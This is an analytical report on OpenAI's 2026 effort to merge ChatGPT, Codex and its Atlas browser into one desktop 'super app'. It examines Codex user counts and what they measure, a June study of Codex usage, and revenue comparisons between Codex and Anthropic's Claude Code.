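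OpenAI used "superapp" to mean one desktop app combining ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser, which had little to do with services like ordering food. It confirmed the plan on 19 March 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to Combine ChatGPT, Codex and Browser into One Superapp* (2026). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff in a memo that the company was "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks", the news site The Keyword reported. The merger was meant to fix the lack of focus behind the "side quests" she had criticised that month. Simo also wrote on X that companies have to double down on new bets that start to work, "like we're seeing now with Codex", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026).

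OpenAI (2026) gave its fullest definition of the super app on 31 March, when it announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The product would combine "ChatGPT, Codex, browsing, and our broader agentic capabilities". OpenAI argued that users "do not want disconnected tools". It also said the super app was a distribution strategy, because people who used ChatGPT in daily life would bring it to work. At the time, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and Codex had just over 2 million. If 1% of ChatGPT users started using Codex, that would add 9 million people, more than four times its existing users.

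MacStories' *OpenAI Bets Big on Building an Everything App* was sceptical. Its writer had seen a law firm replace its BlackBerrys with the iPhones employees were demanding, so OpenAI's argument had a precedent, but such cases were rare. The writer accepted that AI might be different because it could act as a layer on top of ordinary operating systems, but still thought OpenAI would probably fail.

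### What OpenAI said in April

OpenAI's announcement of the April update doesn't use the phrase "super app." Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, used it at the press briefing, saying, "We're building the super app out in the open." He added that "This release is about developers" and that a wider audience would come later. Engadget, which reported both remarks, wrote that OpenAI was not releasing the super app that day.

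Several headline writers treated the plan as a finished product. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Codex Into AI ‘Super-App’ for Millions of Developers* is more careful in its text, which describes a super app as the goal of the roadmap. It also quotes, via Ars Technica, a longer version of Sottiaux's remark, in which he called the approach "the sneaky thing" and said OpenAI was evolving the super app out of Codex. The Bridge Chronicle and Republic World ran similar headlines. MacStories' *OpenAI Unveils Codex “Superapp” Update with Computer Use* went further in its text, saying that the promised app had turned out to be Codex, which proved nearly right three months later.

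The April app was about half finished by OpenAI's definition of a super app. It included Codex and much of the agentic side, since it could operate other programs and return to a task days later. Its browser let users comment on pages, but Codex could not yet navigate the web on its own. Atlas remained a separate program. The app used ChatGPT only for login, so users had to open another app for an ordinary conversation.

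### Why build on a coding agent?

Codex made sense as the base for a super app, even though ChatGPT had far more users, because it already had most of what is hard to build. It could work with files, run programs and keep going on long tasks, within rules about what it could do without asking. Adding conversation to such an agent is easier than adding those abilities to a chat app.

OpenAI had already tried an agent for browsing websites and filling in forms, called Operator, but it largely failed to catch on. Sottiaux told Nolan that the models had not been ready, and OpenAI often had to confine Operator to a narrow sandbox because it made mistakes. An agent mode released in 2025 reportedly lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for, according to The Decoder.

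Codex users, by contrast, had found other uses for it. Heath (2026), who interviewed the Codex team in the week OpenAI announced the end of Sora, wrote that the company was moving resources because coding agents were becoming useful for much more than coding. OpenAI told MacStories in April that half of Codex's users were already giving it non-coding tasks, though such tasks could be a much smaller share of the work. The Decoder guessed in March that this share was still in the low single digits. Office staff also drifted towards programming. OpenAI reported that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the work its own business staff did with Codex. OpenAI's staff aren't typical office workers, but this is some evidence for keeping both kinds of work in one app.

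MacStories doubted that one app could hold so much, especially on a phone, and wondered whether tools for office work and programming could coexist "without alienating some segment of the app's users". A programmer may want a terminal and a line-by-line comparison of changed code on screen, which an accountant has no use for. Nolan questioned whether businesses wanted an all-in-one app, because large buyers tend to distrust platforms marketed as doing everything and prefer tools that fit their existing systems. Sottiaux answered that the technology for home and work "doesn't look that different". That is probably true, but it doesn't address Nolan's doubt about what companies want to buy.

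OpenAI's June release partly met both objections. *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026) introduced six plugins for particular jobs, containing 62 apps and 110 skills in total. The sales plugin could prepare a customer meeting and update the records in Salesforce afterwards, and the investment banking plugin could compare similar companies and draft pitch materials. The others covered data analysis, creative production, product design and investing in listed shares. Everyone would use the same app, with plugins to adapt it to each job. Business customers also got a preview of Sites, which lets Codex build a small web app, such as a dashboard, and host it for colleagues.

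### The July merger

Within a week of that release, OpenAI was promising to launch the combined app in weeks, according to *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks* (Chang, 2026). "Chat is dead," a senior employee told the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's summary. OpenAI had by then promoted Sottiaux to run its core products for consumers, businesses and developers. He told Nolan that Codex would be the engine of the new app and that the aim was a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which he meant one assistant that becomes more capable and more personal over time. Nolan also saw a financial motive, because OpenAI was preparing to go public and wanted investors to see it as more than a chatbot company.

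The merger came on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks built with Codex technology, and a desktop app with three parts called Chat, Work and Codex. Everyone, including people on the free plan, could use all three on the desktop. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, wrote in Engadget that the "long-awaited super app is here". Vaughan (2026), in *OpenAI's Superapp Pivot*, had guessed in March that it would take until the last quarter of 2026 or early 2027.

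When people updated the Codex app as usual, it became the new ChatGPT app, and OpenAI renamed the existing ChatGPT app ChatGPT Classic. OpenAI described the Codex app as merging with the new ChatGPT app, but it had actually moved ChatGPT into Codex and given the result ChatGPT's name, which makes sense for a company counting on ChatGPT's audience. Developers could still open the app in Codex by default and keep the Codex logo as its icon.

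OpenAI dropped Atlas as a separate browser in the merger. It had launched Atlas only the previous autumn, as Chris (2026) noted in *OpenAI bündelt Codex, ChatGPT Work und Browser in einer App* on the German site ifun.de. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*, Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August, so its users had a month to move their bookmarks. OpenAI rebuilt parts of it as a browser inside the desktop app and as an extension that puts ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar. By the end of August, the extension also worked in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. OpenAI seems to have given up on replacing people's browsers and now adds ChatGPT to the ones they already use.

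### Confusion between Work and Codex

In late March Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, had told Heath that the goal for the combined product was "no modes for us," according to Vaughan. The July app had three modes, and two of them, Work and Codex, overlapped heavily. They used the same technology and, The Decoder reported, the same usage allowance. Someone who wanted a dashboard built from sales data could reasonably have picked either.

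Work also came in two versions. The web and phone version ran in OpenAI's cloud, while the desktop version could also use the files and programs on the computer. At launch, cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop app, and desktop conversations stayed on the machine where they began. A report assigned by phone would therefore have been missing from the desktop app, though it would have appeared on the website. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and captioned it "trying (unsuccessfully) to clarify ChatGPT Work".

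There were smaller problems too. The Decoder found that the Windows link on the download page still led to the Codex app. Chris called the new app sluggish and warned that people who had never used Codex would have a lot to get used to.

A week after the launch, OpenAI rearranged the app, according to the release notes in its *ChatGPT Business* (2026). Users now switch between ChatGPT and Codex, and within ChatGPT they choose Chat for quick questions or Work for whole tasks. The same update made it easier to continue Work on another device. By separating programmers from everyone else, OpenAI in effect accepted MacStories' worry about serving both groups in one space.

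### The app in autumn 2026

ChatGPT still had separate modes at the end of October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that when GPT-6 reached the Chat tab on 7 October, the models behind Work and Codex did not change. Some features were also limited to certain modes, such as a game of Snake that some users could play while waiting for an image, which was unavailable in Work. But OpenAI was making the underlying parts more alike. In September it announced that it would retire custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users could build long before Codex, and move them to plugins.

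ChatGPT was meanwhile coming closer to the older kind of super app. In August Work began handling errands on websites that require a login, such as booking an appointment at the DMV, the American driving-licence office. In October OpenAI let shoppers see how clothes might look on them and opened a personal finance feature to free users in the United States. At its developer conference on 29 September it introduced dots, agents with their own cloud computers that keep working between conversations. They closely resemble the "always-on personal agent" that Sottiaux described in February. People could also sign in to other companies' products with a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) invited outside developers to launch their products to 1.2 billion weekly users inside ChatGPT.

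Payments followed on 13 November. ChatGPT Wallet lets a dot buy a sweater or book a hotel, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. The user saves a card once, then checks the merchant, items and total before approving each purchase, for example with Face ID. Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card number.

ChatGPT still differs from WeChat in that people use WeChat to talk to each other, which gives them a strong reason to stay. Some American subscribers have been able to text their dot since late October, but a dot can text only its owner. OpenAI has started to build shared workspaces, where colleagues can edit the same document or slides, and these may eventually give people a similar reason to stay.

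Codex itself got little of this. Its main additions in September were a tool for reviewing pull requests, scheduled security scans of code and reusable cloud environments for coding tasks. OpenAI had promoted Codex in April as an agent for almost everything, but by autumn most of that role had moved to Work and the dots.

### How different was Anthropic's approach?

Anthropic kept Claude Code and Claude Cowork as separate products, but by March its desktop app included both, along with the Claude chatbot, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI saw its own merger partly as a way to compete with that app. OpenAI's Chat, Work and Codex match Anthropic's three products almost exactly. If a super app only has to combine a chatbot, an office agent and a coding agent, Anthropic built one first.

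The two office agents also divide work between devices in much the same way. iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent with GPT-5.6 models* compares ChatGPT Work with Cowork, whose desktop app handles local files and deeper control of the computer, while phones and the web are better for starting tasks and checking on them. Anthropic's users also have to choose between overlapping products, since Cowork and Claude Code share the same underlying system. The choice was more awkward for OpenAI because Embiricos had wanted to spare users from having to make it.

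The companies differed more in what else they were willing to add. As of March, Anthropic had deliberately stayed out of image, audio and video generation and concentrated on businesses and programmers. It let Claude work in the user's existing browser instead of launching its own. OpenAI was trying to turn hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users into customers for an agent, so it had much more reason to add shopping, personal finance and payments than a company that sells mainly to businesses.

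## How many people used Codex, and what do the figures count?

OpenAI reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users in late February 2026 and more than 35 million weekly users on 29 September. The second figure also counts people who used ChatGPT Work, whom OpenAI began to include in July. Its last figure for Codex alone appears to be the 5 million it gave in early June.

Codex was growing quickly before the April update but slowed soon afterwards. Anthropic has published much less about Claude Code's users, so outsiders can't tell which product had more.

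### OpenAI's figures from February to September

The first two figures in the table come from OpenAI's funding announcements, *Scaling AI for everyone* and *Accelerating the next phase of AI*. Altman announced 3 million weekly users on 8 April, according to Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026). That was eight days before the update. The next million took two weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*. The September figure comes from OpenAI's developer conference, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) and 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026).

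| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted | Description of the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 1.6 million | Codex | Weekly users |
| 31 March | Over 2 million | Codex | Weekly users |
| 8 April | 3 million | Codex | Weekly users |
| 16 April | More than 3 million | Codex | Developers who use it every week |
| 21 April | 4 million | Codex | Weekly active users |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | Codex | Weekly active users |
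| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Active users |
| 14 July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Active users |
| 16 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Active users |
| 21 July | More than 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Weekly users |
| About 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Weekly active users |
| 29 September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Weekly users |

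Reports disagree about when Codex reached 8 million in July. 董 says it reached 6 million on 12 July, 7 million about a day later and 8 million "by Sunday", but 12 July was itself a Sunday. 凤凰网 says the allowance reset for 8 million came at 3 a.m. on 15 July in China, which was noon on 14 July in San Francisco.

None of these announcements defines an active user. The term could include anyone who opens the app, sends one request, or has an automation run while they are away. Automations became more important to the count after the April update, which let Codex continue a task by itself for weeks. 凤凰网 complained in July that OpenAI no longer stated the period its user figures covered, although reports of the 10 million figure a few days later again described weekly users.

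The figures also include ChatGPT's free users, who gained access to Codex in February. The July total counted weekly users, not paid seats, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026).

### How the July change affected the count

After the July merger, a ChatGPT user who asked Work for a slide deck counted towards the same total as a programmer using Codex. 凤凰网 asked how many of the new users had moved over from the old Codex app and how many were ChatGPT users trying an agent for the first time, but OpenAI hasn't said. It is also unclear whether someone who used both products in a week counted once or twice.

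Some headlines credited the total to Codex alone. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) opens with the claim that Codex has 20 million active users, but a few lines later it cites internal OpenAI data, obtained by CNBC, that gives about the same number for the company's coding and work agents together. Sacra likewise describes the 20 million as users of OpenAI's "AI coding and work products". The figure almost certainly covers both kinds of product.

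A rough calculation suggests that Work accounted for much of the growth. If Codex alone had kept growing from 5 million users at the average rate it showed from mid-April to early June, it would have had about 18 million by 29 September. At the slower rate of June and early July, it would have had fewer than 9 million. Either way, at least about half of the 35 million or more users would have come from Work or from faster growth in Codex after the merger.

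An outside estimate also fits this explanation. The data firm TickerTrends, cited by 虎嗅网, estimates that Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. OpenAI's combined total grew by at least 40% over the same period, from about 7 million to more than 10 million. Growth in Work could explain the difference, though TickerTrends may be measuring something else.

Altman wrote on 14 July that use of OpenAI's agents had grown 2.5 times in a week. The number of users, 8 million, was at most 60% higher than in early June, so the average user must have been doing more. The new model and looser limits that week would explain this.

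### Do the growth claims fit together?

OpenAI wrote in February that weekly users had "more than tripled since the start of the year to 1.6M", which implies at most a little over 500,000 on 1 January. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gave a total of more than 5 million, "up more than 6x" since the desktop app came out on 2 February, which implies about 800,000 users at the app's launch. The two claims are compatible if Codex grew from about 500,000 to 800,000 users during January, which is plausible.

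The figures conflict only if the tripling began in February. Kahn reported in early March that users had more than tripled with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on 5 February. A February start would mean that Codex had about 500,000 users when the app was launched and grew more than ninefold by June, which OpenAI is unlikely to have described as "more than 6x". Fast Company's *Inside OpenAI’s fast-growing Codex* (2026) also dates the tripling from the start of the year, so it probably took two months rather than one.

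Other starting figures are close to these but don't match exactly:

- 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, both put Codex at about 600,000 users at the start of 2026. That is slightly too high, since tripling it would give 1.8 million.
- OpenAI's March announcement has Codex "up 5x" to over 2 million, which implies about 400,000.
- Sottiaux said in July that Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February. This fits the beginning of the month but not the end.

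Johnston and colleagues, in their June study of Codex, write that weekly active users grew "more than fivefold" between 1 January and 1 June. Growth from 500,000 to 5 million would be tenfold. "More than fivefold" would still be true, but it would be an odd way to describe that growth, so the researchers may have counted users differently from OpenAI's public figures. Axios also first reported the growth since February as fivefold, then corrected it to sixfold.

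### Did the April update speed up growth?

The update probably didn't raise Codex's growth rate for long. Codex grew from 1.6 million users on 4 March, when Kahn's article appeared, to 3 million on 16 April. That is about 1.5% a day, enough to double the number of users every 47 days. It then grew to 5 million by 2 June, or about 1.1% a day, which would double the number every 64 days. Codex added more users per day after the update, about 43,000 compared with 33,000 before, but from a larger base.

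Rounded milestones make this comparison unreliable. "More than 3 million" could mean anything up to 4 million, and "more than 5 million" anything up to 6 million. Daily growth could therefore have been between 1.3% and 2.1% before the update and between 0.5% and 1.5% after it. The ranges overlap slightly, so these figures alone can't rule out that the daily rate stayed the same.

Codex had reached 3 million users by 8 April and 4 million by 21 April, so OpenAI's figure on the day of the update was already out of date. The table below uses the dates on which Codex passed each million, which are more useful.

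| Period | Change in users | Average growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 8 April | 1.6 to 3 million | 1.6% |
| 8 to 21 April | 3 to 4 million | 2.2% |
| 21 April to 2 June | 4 to 5 million | 0.5% |
| 2 June to 12 July | 5 to 6 million, including Work at the end | 0.5% |
| 12 to 21 July | 6 to 10 million, with Work | 5.8% |
| 21 July to 21 August | 10 to 20 million, with Work | 2.3% |
| 21 August to 29 September | 20 to 35 million, with Work | 1.4% |

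The fastest growth before July came in the 13 days around the update, but the update was available for only the last five of them. Without daily figures, nobody can tell whether the new users arrived before or after it. It may have brought a short burst of sign-ups. Growth then slowed sharply. Even if Codex had just under 6 million users on 2 June, it would have grown by only 1.0% a day since 21 April, well below its pace in March.

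The slowdown is surprising because OpenAI released a better model, GPT-5.5, on 23 April, two days after the 4 million announcement. But Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on 6 May, which removed one reason to switch to Codex. The staged rollout also kept computer use, the update's main feature, from many people until June.

Several other things drew people to Codex in the same months. Fast Company credits the growth in January and February to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and the new desktop app. OpenAI also opened Codex to free users in February and began its allowance resets in April. The resets probably increased usage more than the number of users. Subscribers who have run out of allowance have already been active that week, so a reset lets them do more work without adding anyone to the count. The resets might still have attracted newcomers, particularly people annoyed with Claude's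 limits.

The July jump is easier to explain, but its causes are just as hard to separate. GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work and the merged app all came out on 9 July, and OpenAI loosened its limits within days. Codex had grown by no more than 20% in the 40 days before it passed 6 million, then the combined total grew by two-thirds in nine days. Something that week had a far larger effect than the April update, and the most likely explanation is exposure to ChatGPT's large audience.

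### Developers, office workers and overlapping counts

On 8 April Altman celebrated 3 million weekly "users" of Codex. OpenAI called them "developers" when it announced the update eight days later, almost certainly as a loose name for everyone who used Codex. Digital Applied repeated the term when it wrote of 4 million weekly active developers.

OpenAI itself contradicted the label that month when it told MacStories that half of Codex's users gave it non-coding tasks. In June it said knowledge workers, such as analysts, lawyers and salespeople, made up about 20% of users. The first figure counts users by the tasks they gave Codex and the second counts them by occupation, so the difference doesn't show a fall in non-coding use.

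Suppose a programmer sends Codex ten requests in a month, seven about code and three about a budget. The programmer belongs to the half who give Codex some non-coding work. But Johnston and colleagues classify users by the type of request they make most often over 30 days, so they would count this programmer as a developer. OpenAI probably used a similar method for its 20%. If so, both figures can be right, and the 20% would count only people who use Codex *mainly* for office work, about 1 million of the 5 million.

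OpenAI also reported that the number of knowledge workers using Codex was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. But there was only one knowledge worker for every four developers, so the smaller group could grow much faster and still add fewer people. For example, if Codex had 4 million developers and 1 million knowledge workers, and the groups grew by 10% and 30% in a month, it would gain 400,000 developers and 300,000 knowledge workers.

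Some of OpenAI's other growth figures are larger but less informative, because growth multiples don't show how many users were added. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that weekly Codex users at large companies had grown 108-fold in legal jobs since February, 41-fold in sales and only fivefold in engineering. If a company went from one user to 108 in its legal department and from 1,000 to 5,000 in engineering, it would match those rates, but nearly all its new users would be engineers.

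Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, based on an early look at the knowledge-work report, listed data analysis as the fastest-growing task among knowledge workers, "up 110% week over week". At that rate, data analysis would grow almost 400-fold in eight weeks, so the figure must describe a brief spurt or growth from a small starting number.

### The June study of Codex users

The study by Johnston and colleagues is the most detailed public evidence on how people use Codex. The researchers analysed OpenAI's usage records up to 11 June 2026 and compared individual accounts, organisations' accounts and OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers sorted the requests by type so that the researchers didn't have to see users' messages.

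All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. Three also hold posts at business schools, and two of those, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, stressed that every figure in the study comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can't check the results against the company's records, but the results may still be right, and some are unflattering to Codex.

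Codex adoption depended heavily on account type. The table shows the share of ChatGPT or Codex users who had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and Codex's share of all the tokens the two products generated for those users.

| Type of account | People who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisation | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

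The first row agrees with OpenAI's public totals. Five million Codex users would be about 0.5% of ChatGPT's 900 million. Among organisations, the share of people using Codex was close to zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). So Codex had made real progress at work by June, but most of OpenAI's customers had never used it.

The two columns differ so much because agents write far more than chatbots do. The gap was even wider among engineers at outside organisations. On average, these engineers got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of the group's tokens. For example, three engineers might use only ChatGPT and receive 10,000 tokens each, while a fourth uses only Codex and receives 225,000. Their average Codex share would be 25%, but Codex would have produced 88% of their tokens. A reader who saw only the second figure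 could wrongly conclude that nearly all of them had switched to agents.

Token counts don't measure finished work either. The study reports that monthly token output grew more than fiftyfold between November and June for the median OpenAI researcher, and thirteenfold for the median employee in a legal role. That doesn't mean the legal staff completed 13 times as much work. OpenAI's staff also had no usage limits and received training in Codex, so their usage is a poor guide to how other companies will use it, as the researchers acknowledge.

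#### Running several agents at once

Most customers weren't giving work to several coding agents at the same time, which is one supposed advantage of using them. In the week before 11 June, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of those in organisations never had two agents working at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users ran just one at a time, and 28.6% had at least five running together at some point.

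According to Axios, a knowledge-work report that OpenAI had published nine days earlier found that more than 60% of users ran more than one Codex task at once at some point during the day. That is nearly twice the weekly figure, though a daily figure should be lower because a person has fewer chances in a day. Johnston and colleagues counted only tasks in separate conversations that overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and a looser definition in the earlier report might explain some of the difference. Their figure deserves more trust because its definition is published.

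Agents ran for long periods mainly at OpenAI, where the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees in the top 1% each had about 71 hours or more of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

#### Tasks of more than eight hours

The study also found that people were giving Codex much bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May the share was 25.6%. For requests of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

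These figures are a model's estimates, based on each request, of how long the job would take a person. They don't measure how long Codex spent on the job or whether it finished. The researchers ran the model on a random 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. A single large request put someone in the eight-hour group for the whole month, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all requests were that large.

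A count of requests doesn't show whether the work was done correctly. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, told Axios that he had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's rival product, to update a five-year-old paper on voting by mail. It gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little guidance. A graduate student Hall hired to check the work found that Claude had failed to collect some data and miscoded other data. Despite these errors, the job would have counted as a large task, because a person would have needed far more than eight hours to do it.

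People seem to have learned to use Codex in more sophisticated ways. The share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Some of those skills came preinstalled, but Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth especially to plugins and to skills that users or their companies had written. The April update, which added 90 plugins, may have contributed more to this change than to the number of users.

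The study can't show whether people were choosing Codex over Claude Code, because it covers only OpenAI's products. An engineer who wrote all their code with Claude and sometimes asked ChatGPT a question would appear in it as someone who hadn't adopted agents.

### What is known about Claude Code's users

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a total for Claude Code's users. In its February funding announcement, it said that weekly active users had doubled since 1 January, but it didn't give the starting figure. It has discussed revenue much more openly.

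According to DoNews' *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, Anthropic released a study on 16 June of how people use Claude Code, covering about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. The 235,000 is a sample size. The study covered an average of only 1.7 sessions per person over seven months, although the brief puts average use at 20 hours a week. The study found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions while Claude did about 80% of the execution. It is useful for comparing how people work with agents, but not for estimating how many people use them.

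Two outside estimates put Claude Code well ahead of Codex at the start of 2026, but they differ on how far. Asplund estimated that Codex had 40% as many users as Claude Code in January. If Codex had between 500,000 and 800,000 users, Claude Code would have had between 1.3 million and 2 million. 虎嗅网's June article says Codex had less than a quarter of Claude Code's users early in the year, which would give Claude Code more than 2 million even at the lower Codex figure. That comparison may be unreliable, because the article also says Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in the first quarter, although OpenAI had announced 1.6 million in February.

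Claude Code's lead in users had probably narrowed by summer. TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code grew 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, a quarter of its estimate for Codex. But growth rates don't show which product has more users, and TickerTrends, as an outside firm, can't see either company's records.

Public download counts are a poor guide to how many people use Codex. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding tools, follows downloads of Codex from npm, a library from which programmers install software. In the week from 30 April to 6 May, daily downloads jumped to between 30 and 50 times their usual level, then quickly fell back. The highest weekly total was 130.5 million, when Codex had perhaps 4 or 5 million weekly users. Amplifying attributes the jump to automated systems, which can download a program again every time they test code. People who use only the desktop app may never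 download anything from npm.

For a fair comparison, both companies would have to count the same action, such as manually sending at least one request, over the same week and leave out scheduled runs. Even then, Anthropic might not know how many people use some accounts, because companies can also buy access to Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon. Many developers use both products and would appear in both totals. The nearest equivalent to OpenAI's 35 million would be a combined figure for Claude Code and Cowork.

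## Did Codex catch up with Claude Code after April?

Codex largely caught up with Claude Code in quality, and it often did the same work for less money. It probably didn't catch up in revenue. Among American businesses, OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic in March and slightly behind in October. Developers' opinions seem to have shifted back and forth as each company released new models.

### Revenue of the two companies

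At the end of 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than twice Anthropic's. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic had reached about $65 billion and OpenAI just over $40 billion, according to 虎嗅网. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's most recent figure, about $81 billion on 31 October, from a filing with the American securities regulator. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely grown in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

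These totals exaggerate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), while OpenAI's $50 billion leaves out its partners' share.

Many outlets reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) later explained that this figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. On that basis, the companies were almost level at the end of September, with Anthropic at about $71 billion. Anthropic pulled ahead by adding $10 billion in October, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news brief.

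The other way to make the totals comparable is to subtract the partners' share from Anthropic's. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, claimed in April that this share was $8 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion. If the proportion hasn't changed, Anthropic's $81 billion falls to about $59 billion, against OpenAI's $50 billion. Dresser was not a neutral source, and her figure is old. Still, both methods put Anthropic ahead by roughly 15% to 20% in the autumn, far less than the 62% lead in the headline totals.

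Quarterly revenue is more reliable than annualised revenue because it isn't extrapolated from a shorter period. Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in the second quarter, with $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion. For the third quarter, Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at about $17 billion, and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's at $10 billion. OpenAI's revenue therefore grew by about 49% and Anthropic's by about 45%. In the previous quarter, Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled while OpenAI's grew by 18%, so OpenAI had at least stopped growing more slowly than Anthropic.

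Anthropic's jump in October should be treated with some caution. Its annualised revenue rose by 14% that month, but customers of Ramp, the corporate card company, increased their token spending on Anthropic by only 0.5%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Both figures can be right, since Anthropic also sells to foreign companies and to large corporations that don't use Ramp. But one unusually good month can raise an annualised figure a lot, and the filing includes a warning that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

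### Estimates for Claude Code and Codex alone

Both companies also earn money from many other products, and the figures for their coding agents alone are less reliable. The most detailed come from the data firm TickerTrends. It estimates Claude Code's revenue by starting with the annualised figure of $2.5 billion that Anthropic announced in February and projecting it forward with its own tracking data.

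虎嗅网 reports that Claude Code passed $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. Growth then stalled, and TickerTrends put Claude Code at $14.3 billion on 6 July and $14.5 billion on 3 August, before it rose to $15.1 billion a week later.

OpenAI has given no revenue figure for Codex that TickerTrends could start from, so the firm estimates the revenue of OpenAI's whole enterprise business and assumes that 45% of it comes from Codex. This gave an estimate of $8.8 billion for Codex on 10 August and the four-week growth of 20.8% mentioned earlier.

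The 20.8% is therefore an estimate of how fast OpenAI's enterprise business grew. If a bank bought ChatGPT for its call centre, TickerTrends would credit Codex with 45% of the money. The size of the gap also depends on that 45% guess. Claude Code would be 2.6 times as large as Codex if Codex brought in 30% of enterprise revenue, and 1.3 times as large if it brought in 60%. Codex would need a share of about 77% to match Claude Code, which seems unlikely because OpenAI also sells ChatGPT and direct access to its models. Claude Code was probably still ahead in August, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

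Claude Code's revenue was about 2.5 times Codex's at the start of the year, according to the rough figures from then. On TickerTrends' assumption, it was 2.4 times Codex's in early July and 1.7 times five weeks later. If these estimates are roughly right, Codex grew about as fast as Claude Code in the first half of the year, including the weeks after the April update. It gained on Claude Code only in the summer, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and moved Codex into the ChatGPT app.

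Internal OpenAI figures support part of this account. According to 虎嗅网, CNBC reported in August that OpenAI's annualised enterprise revenue had grown by more than 50% since the start of the quarter, compared with 35% for the company as a whole. OpenAI's managers named Codex as one of the main causes.

虎嗅网 explains Claude Code's slowdown mostly by saturation. Programmers were the easiest people to win over because they already work at a computer, their tasks are clear and they can run tests to check whether the work is done. By July, Anthropic had won over most of those who were willing. Competition from Codex could have caused the same plateau, as could Anthropic's looser usage limits, because a subscriber who gets more work out of a cheap plan has less reason to buy an expensive one.

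### Which company businesses paid

In Ramp's data, Anthropic gained customers faster than OpenAI after April. In March, 35.2% of the businesses in the sample paid OpenAI and 30.6% paid Anthropic. Kharazian reports that 40.6% paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic in October. Anthropic's share rose by about 14 percentage points and OpenAI's by about five.

Ramp counts a business as an AI company's customer if it paid that company anything during the month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The sample has grown from more than 50,000 businesses in the spring to more than 85,000, so some of the change may come from the added businesses. The figures still don't separate Codex from ChatGPT or Claude Code from Claude.

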